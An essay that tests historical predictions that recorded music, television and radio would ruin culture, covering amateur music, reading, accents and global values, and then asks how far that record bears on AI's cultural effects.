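In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), John Philip Sousa, then America's most famous bandleader, predicted that phonographs and player pianos would eventually make the amateur musician disappear "entirely," along with a host of music teachers. He thought children would stop practicing once they could hear music at home without effort. He also expected village bands to vanish and asked whether the national chest would shrink.

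Sousa admitted to a personal interest. Composers earned nothing from recordings or piano rolls of their work, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. Warfield (2009) notes in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* that modern writers have often called him a hypocrite because his own band recorded so much. But his motives don't settle whether he was right.

Americans bought about 365,000 pianos in 1909 and between 30,000 and 40,000 a year a century later. The population had more than tripled by then, so purchases per person fell to roughly one thirty-fifth of the 1909 level. Playing declined less than this, since pianos last for decades and many people now play guitars or electronic keyboards instead. School bands also flourished after Sousa wrote. No survey from 1906 counted amateurs, so nobody knows how far their numbers fell, but they did not disappear.

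Sousa also misjudged how recordings could help learners. He could not imagine a phonograph inspiring anyone to learn technique, because he thought students needed a living example. Within about fifteen years, Bix Beiderbecke, a teenager in Iowa, was teaching himself the cornet by playing along with jazz records. He became one of the most admired players of the 1920s.

### Mass culture and television

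Adorno and Horkheimer, German philosophers in exile in the United States, argued in *The Culture Industry* (1944) that films, radio and magazines already formed a single uniform system. They expected television to make things drastically worse, so that "by tomorrow" the sameness of all industrial culture would no longer be hidden.

Popular music offers one test of these predictions. In *The evolution of popular music* (2015), Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues used software to group about 17,000 recordings from the American charts between 1960 and 2010 by their chord changes and tone. They found no general trend toward homogenization, according to Queen Mary University of London's *First evolutionary history of 50 years of music charts*, although diversity was falling again by 2010. But Joan Serrà and colleagues, who analyzed a larger set of recordings in 2012, found that the variety of tone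 colors and note-to-note transitions had narrowed since the 1950s.

Both studies begin after film and radio were well established, so neither can show whether those media had already narrowed music. Adorno and Horkheimer would probably have dismissed the chart results. They thought the differences between film studios were as illusory as those between Chrysler and General Motors cars, and they treated the public's enjoyment as part of the system. That makes their general theory almost impossible to test. Their forecast about television is easier to judge, and the sudden, complete sameness they expected did not arrive in pop music.

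Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) argued that television was turning politics, news and education into entertainment. He said that print had trained people to follow long arguments and that television rewarded whatever looked good on screen. He also expected people to enjoy the change.

Some later evidence supports Postman. The political scientist Daniel Hallin found that the average clip of a presidential candidate speaking on American network news shrank from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. Part of that trend came before Postman's book, so it supports his description more than his predictions. A stronger test comes from Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels reached some towns years before others. The economists Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei reported in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019) that people with early access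 were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party over five elections. Those exposed as children also did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less involved in civic life.

Yet long political talk has returned in a form Postman did not expect. Donald Trump's conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan before the 2024 election lasted almost three hours. It shows that an audience raised on television will sit through more than a few seconds of speech, although length does not guarantee good argument. Postman's prediction came partly true, but nobody has a good measure of how much of it did.

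### Reading for pleasure

The decline of reading is the best-documented loss that critics of newer media have warned about. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) used diaries in which 236,270 Americans each recorded one day's activities.

| | 2004 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Read for pleasure that day | 28% | 16% |
| Average reading time across everyone | 23 minutes | 16 minutes |

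The figures include magazines, e-books and audiobooks. Reading time fell less steeply than the number of readers because the remaining readers read for longer, 1 hour 37 minutes a day in 2023, up from 1 hour 23 minutes in 2003. Readers are becoming a smaller and more educated group. People with postgraduate degrees were 2.8 times as likely to read on a given day as those who had not gone beyond high school, and that gap had widened.

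Bone and colleagues did not test what caused the decline in reading. They cite earlier research suggesting that reading has declined since the 1940s. If so, smartphones cannot be the whole explanation, and television is a plausible early contributor.

Unlike the loss of oral epics, the decline in reading is something people are trying to reverse. Britain made 2026 a National Year of Reading, and the National Literacy Trust's *Our latest research shows modest rise in children's reading engagement* (2026) reports the first improvement in five years. Among those aged 8 to 18, 36.1% said they enjoyed reading in their free time, up from a 20-year low of 32.7% in 2025. The survey took place in the first three months of the campaign, so it's too early to tell whether the rise will last. Children aged 5 to 8 enjoyed reading slightly less than the year before, and the gap between poorer and better-off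 children more than doubled.

### Regional accents

Many people expected radio and television to make everyone talk like a newsreader. But the sociolinguist William Labov reported in *Dialect Diversity in America* that the accents of cities such as Chicago, Dallas and Philadelphia differed more than they had a century earlier. He said in a 2006 NPR interview, *American Accent Undergoing Great Vowel Shift*, that the short vowels in words like "pit" and "pat" had been stable for a thousand years before they began to shift around 1950 in the big cities near the Great Lakes. The vowels eventually changed so much that outsiders who heard a Chicagoan say "block" wrote down "black." Small cities were losing their own accents, but their speakers were adopting the regional accent rather than standard English.

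The trend has since reversed, so the prediction's failure is less clear than it looked. In *Boomer Peak or Gen X Cliff*, Renwick, Stanley and colleagues (2023) studied recordings of 135 White speakers from seven generations in Georgia. Southern vowels stayed strong through the baby boomers (born between 1943 and 1964), then declined steeply from the next generation onward. Boomers say "prahz" for "prize", while younger Georgians say "prah-eez", according to the University of Georgia. Younger speakers are moving toward a vowel system found across much of North America, and the Great Lakes pattern has declined too. The largest group of Southerners in Labov's survey were in their forties in the mid-1990s, so he measured the accent close to its height.

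Television is unlikely to be the main cause, because many boomers grew up with it and kept their accents. Renwick and colleagues think migration into Georgia and the stigma of Southern speech probably contributed, though they can't establish this from their recordings. Broadcasting may have mattered more in Italy, where many dialects differ from the standard language far more than American accents differ from each other. The share of Italians speaking mainly dialect at home fell from 32% in the late 1980s to 14% in 2015, but schooling and migration had also been pushing people toward standard Italian.

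The American case shows that whether a prediction seems right can depend on when it is checked. This one would have seemed wrong in 2006, but much of the loss it described now seems to be happening, a generation late and probably for other reasons.

### A single world culture

Many people also predicted that films, television and the internet would make all cultures alike. The World Values Survey, which has repeatedly questioned people around the world since 1981, directly tests this prediction for values. Across 76 countries, national averages had moved further apart by 2022 on 27 of 40 questions. The spread in views on whether homosexuality can be justified more than doubled. The share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

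Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and on the most divisive questions it leveled off in the later surveys. Neighboring countries have become more alike. Forty years of increasingly shared entertainment did not produce shared values, though global media may still have some influence.

Countries can move in the same direction and still grow apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada over about twenty years and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The trend reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), based on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, is therefore compatible with countries growing apart.

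The forecast has been more accurate about things other than values. People in most countries now know many of the same films, brands and songs. Many small languages have also died out, although schools, governments and migration probably contributed more to this than broadcasting did.

### Why the alarms recur

Some alarms were raised so soon after a new medium appeared that they look automatic. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

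Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains the repetition as a cycle with four stages:

1. **Panic.** A new technology takes up more of children's time, and people blame it for whatever already worries them about the young.
2. **Outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by confronting the industry, then ask scientists for answers.
3. **Starting over.** Researchers have no general theory of how media affect people, so they repeat the questions their predecessors asked about the last technology.
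4. **Replacement.** Before they reach firm conclusions, something newer arrives and the worry moves on to it.

Worries about a medium can even reverse. Critics in the eighteenth century warned of "reading mania" among people who read too many novels, whereas campaigners now worry that children read too few.

If Orben is right, people mostly stopped worrying about radio because television had arrived, not because anyone had shown radio was harmless. The end of a panic is therefore weak evidence that the panic was mistaken. Orben does not dismiss all such worries, and writes that seriously harmful technologies may not exist yet but that it is "just a matter of time" until they do. Her account deals mainly with children's health and behavior, so it explains the alarm about radio addiction better than it explains Plato's or Adorno's worries.

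### Does the record apply to AI?

People have often predicted that new media would ruin culture, but total ruin has been rare, which offers some reassurance about AI. Suppose that ten earlier media each had the same independent chance of ruining the culture that adopted them. If that chance had been 25%, all ten would have passed without ruin only about 6% of the time, so a risk that high looks unlikely. If it had been 10%, they would have done so 35% of the time. Ten cases without ruin therefore cannot rule out a 10% risk from AI, even if AI is comparable to the earlier media.

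Claims that AI is unlike anything before it also deserve some suspicion, because people said the same of radio. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote that no lock could keep radio out of the home. She was right that this was new, but radio did not ruin culture.

Everyone who now judges Sousa's prediction grew up with recorded music, which is one reason to distrust the record of past predictions. Taste doesn't change the number of pianos, but it does influence what people choose to count, and few researchers ask how often families sing together. The problem is worst for writing, because a Greek reciter who resented the decline of trained memory could leave a lasting complaint only if somebody wrote it down.

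Failed cultures also leave little evidence. If a new medium had destroyed twenty of a hundred ancient societies, historians who could study only the other eighty would conclude that it was safe. This objection has little force for the phonograph, radio or television, since a society that collapsed in the twentieth century would have left plenty of records, and its neighbors would have noticed. It might matter more for AI, which is reaching nearly every society at once.

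A warning can also prevent the loss it predicts, and a warning that does so is not a false alarm. In 1962 the writer Saunders Lewis warned in a radio lecture that Welsh would die out as a living language early in the 21st century if nothing changed. His lecture inspired a protest movement, and Wales got a Welsh-language television channel in 1982. In the 2021 census, about 538,000 people in Wales said they could speak Welsh.

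The most serious objection to comparing AI with earlier media, raised by Kulveit and colleagues, is that earlier media still needed people to create their content. A phonograph could replace the Sousa Band at a dance only after musicians had made a recording, whereas an AI system can compose the march itself. It can also answer questions, which Socrates complained that written texts could not do, but this gives people even less need to remember or work out the answers themselves.

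How reassuring history looks therefore depends on what AI is compared with:

| AI as | What usually happened in the past | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A new medium, like radio | Some practices shrank, and the culture adapted | Radio could not write its own programs |
| A labor-saving machine, like the powered shears | The old trade disappeared or became a niche | People value some works because a person made them |
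| A more powerful neighboring society | The weaker society often lost much of its language and independence | AI systems still rely on people to build and run them |

None of these reference classes fits every use of AI. Radio is a reasonable guide when people use AI mainly to find and pass on other people's work, but a poor one when AI also creates and chooses the work, as in the Chinese micro-drama industry.

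### How much weight the record can bear

People remember the predictions discussed here because they seem either wise or ridiculous, so nobody can use them to calculate how often such warnings come true. They do justify discounting any forecast that AI will soon ruin all of culture, particularly if it rests only on AI being new. They also suggest that AI is more likely to cause uneven losses in particular skills and habits, some noticed only decades later.

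The history is less reassuring about permanence than about ruin. Hardly any society has given up writing, recorded music or broadcasting after adopting it widely. The Taliban banned television in Afghanistan in 1996, but the ban ended when their government fell in 2001. People adapted to each medium and sometimes saved what it threatened, as they did with the Welsh language, but they did so while the medium remained in use.

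Orben borrows an explanation for this from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on it that changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring technologies that are flexible and easy to correct, and Orben suggests preferring a variety of products to a monopoly, even if that costs more. For AI, that could mean schools that keep teaching some subjects without it, or publishers that can switch between models from different companies. Such precautions are worthwhile whether AI resembles radio or something much more disruptive.
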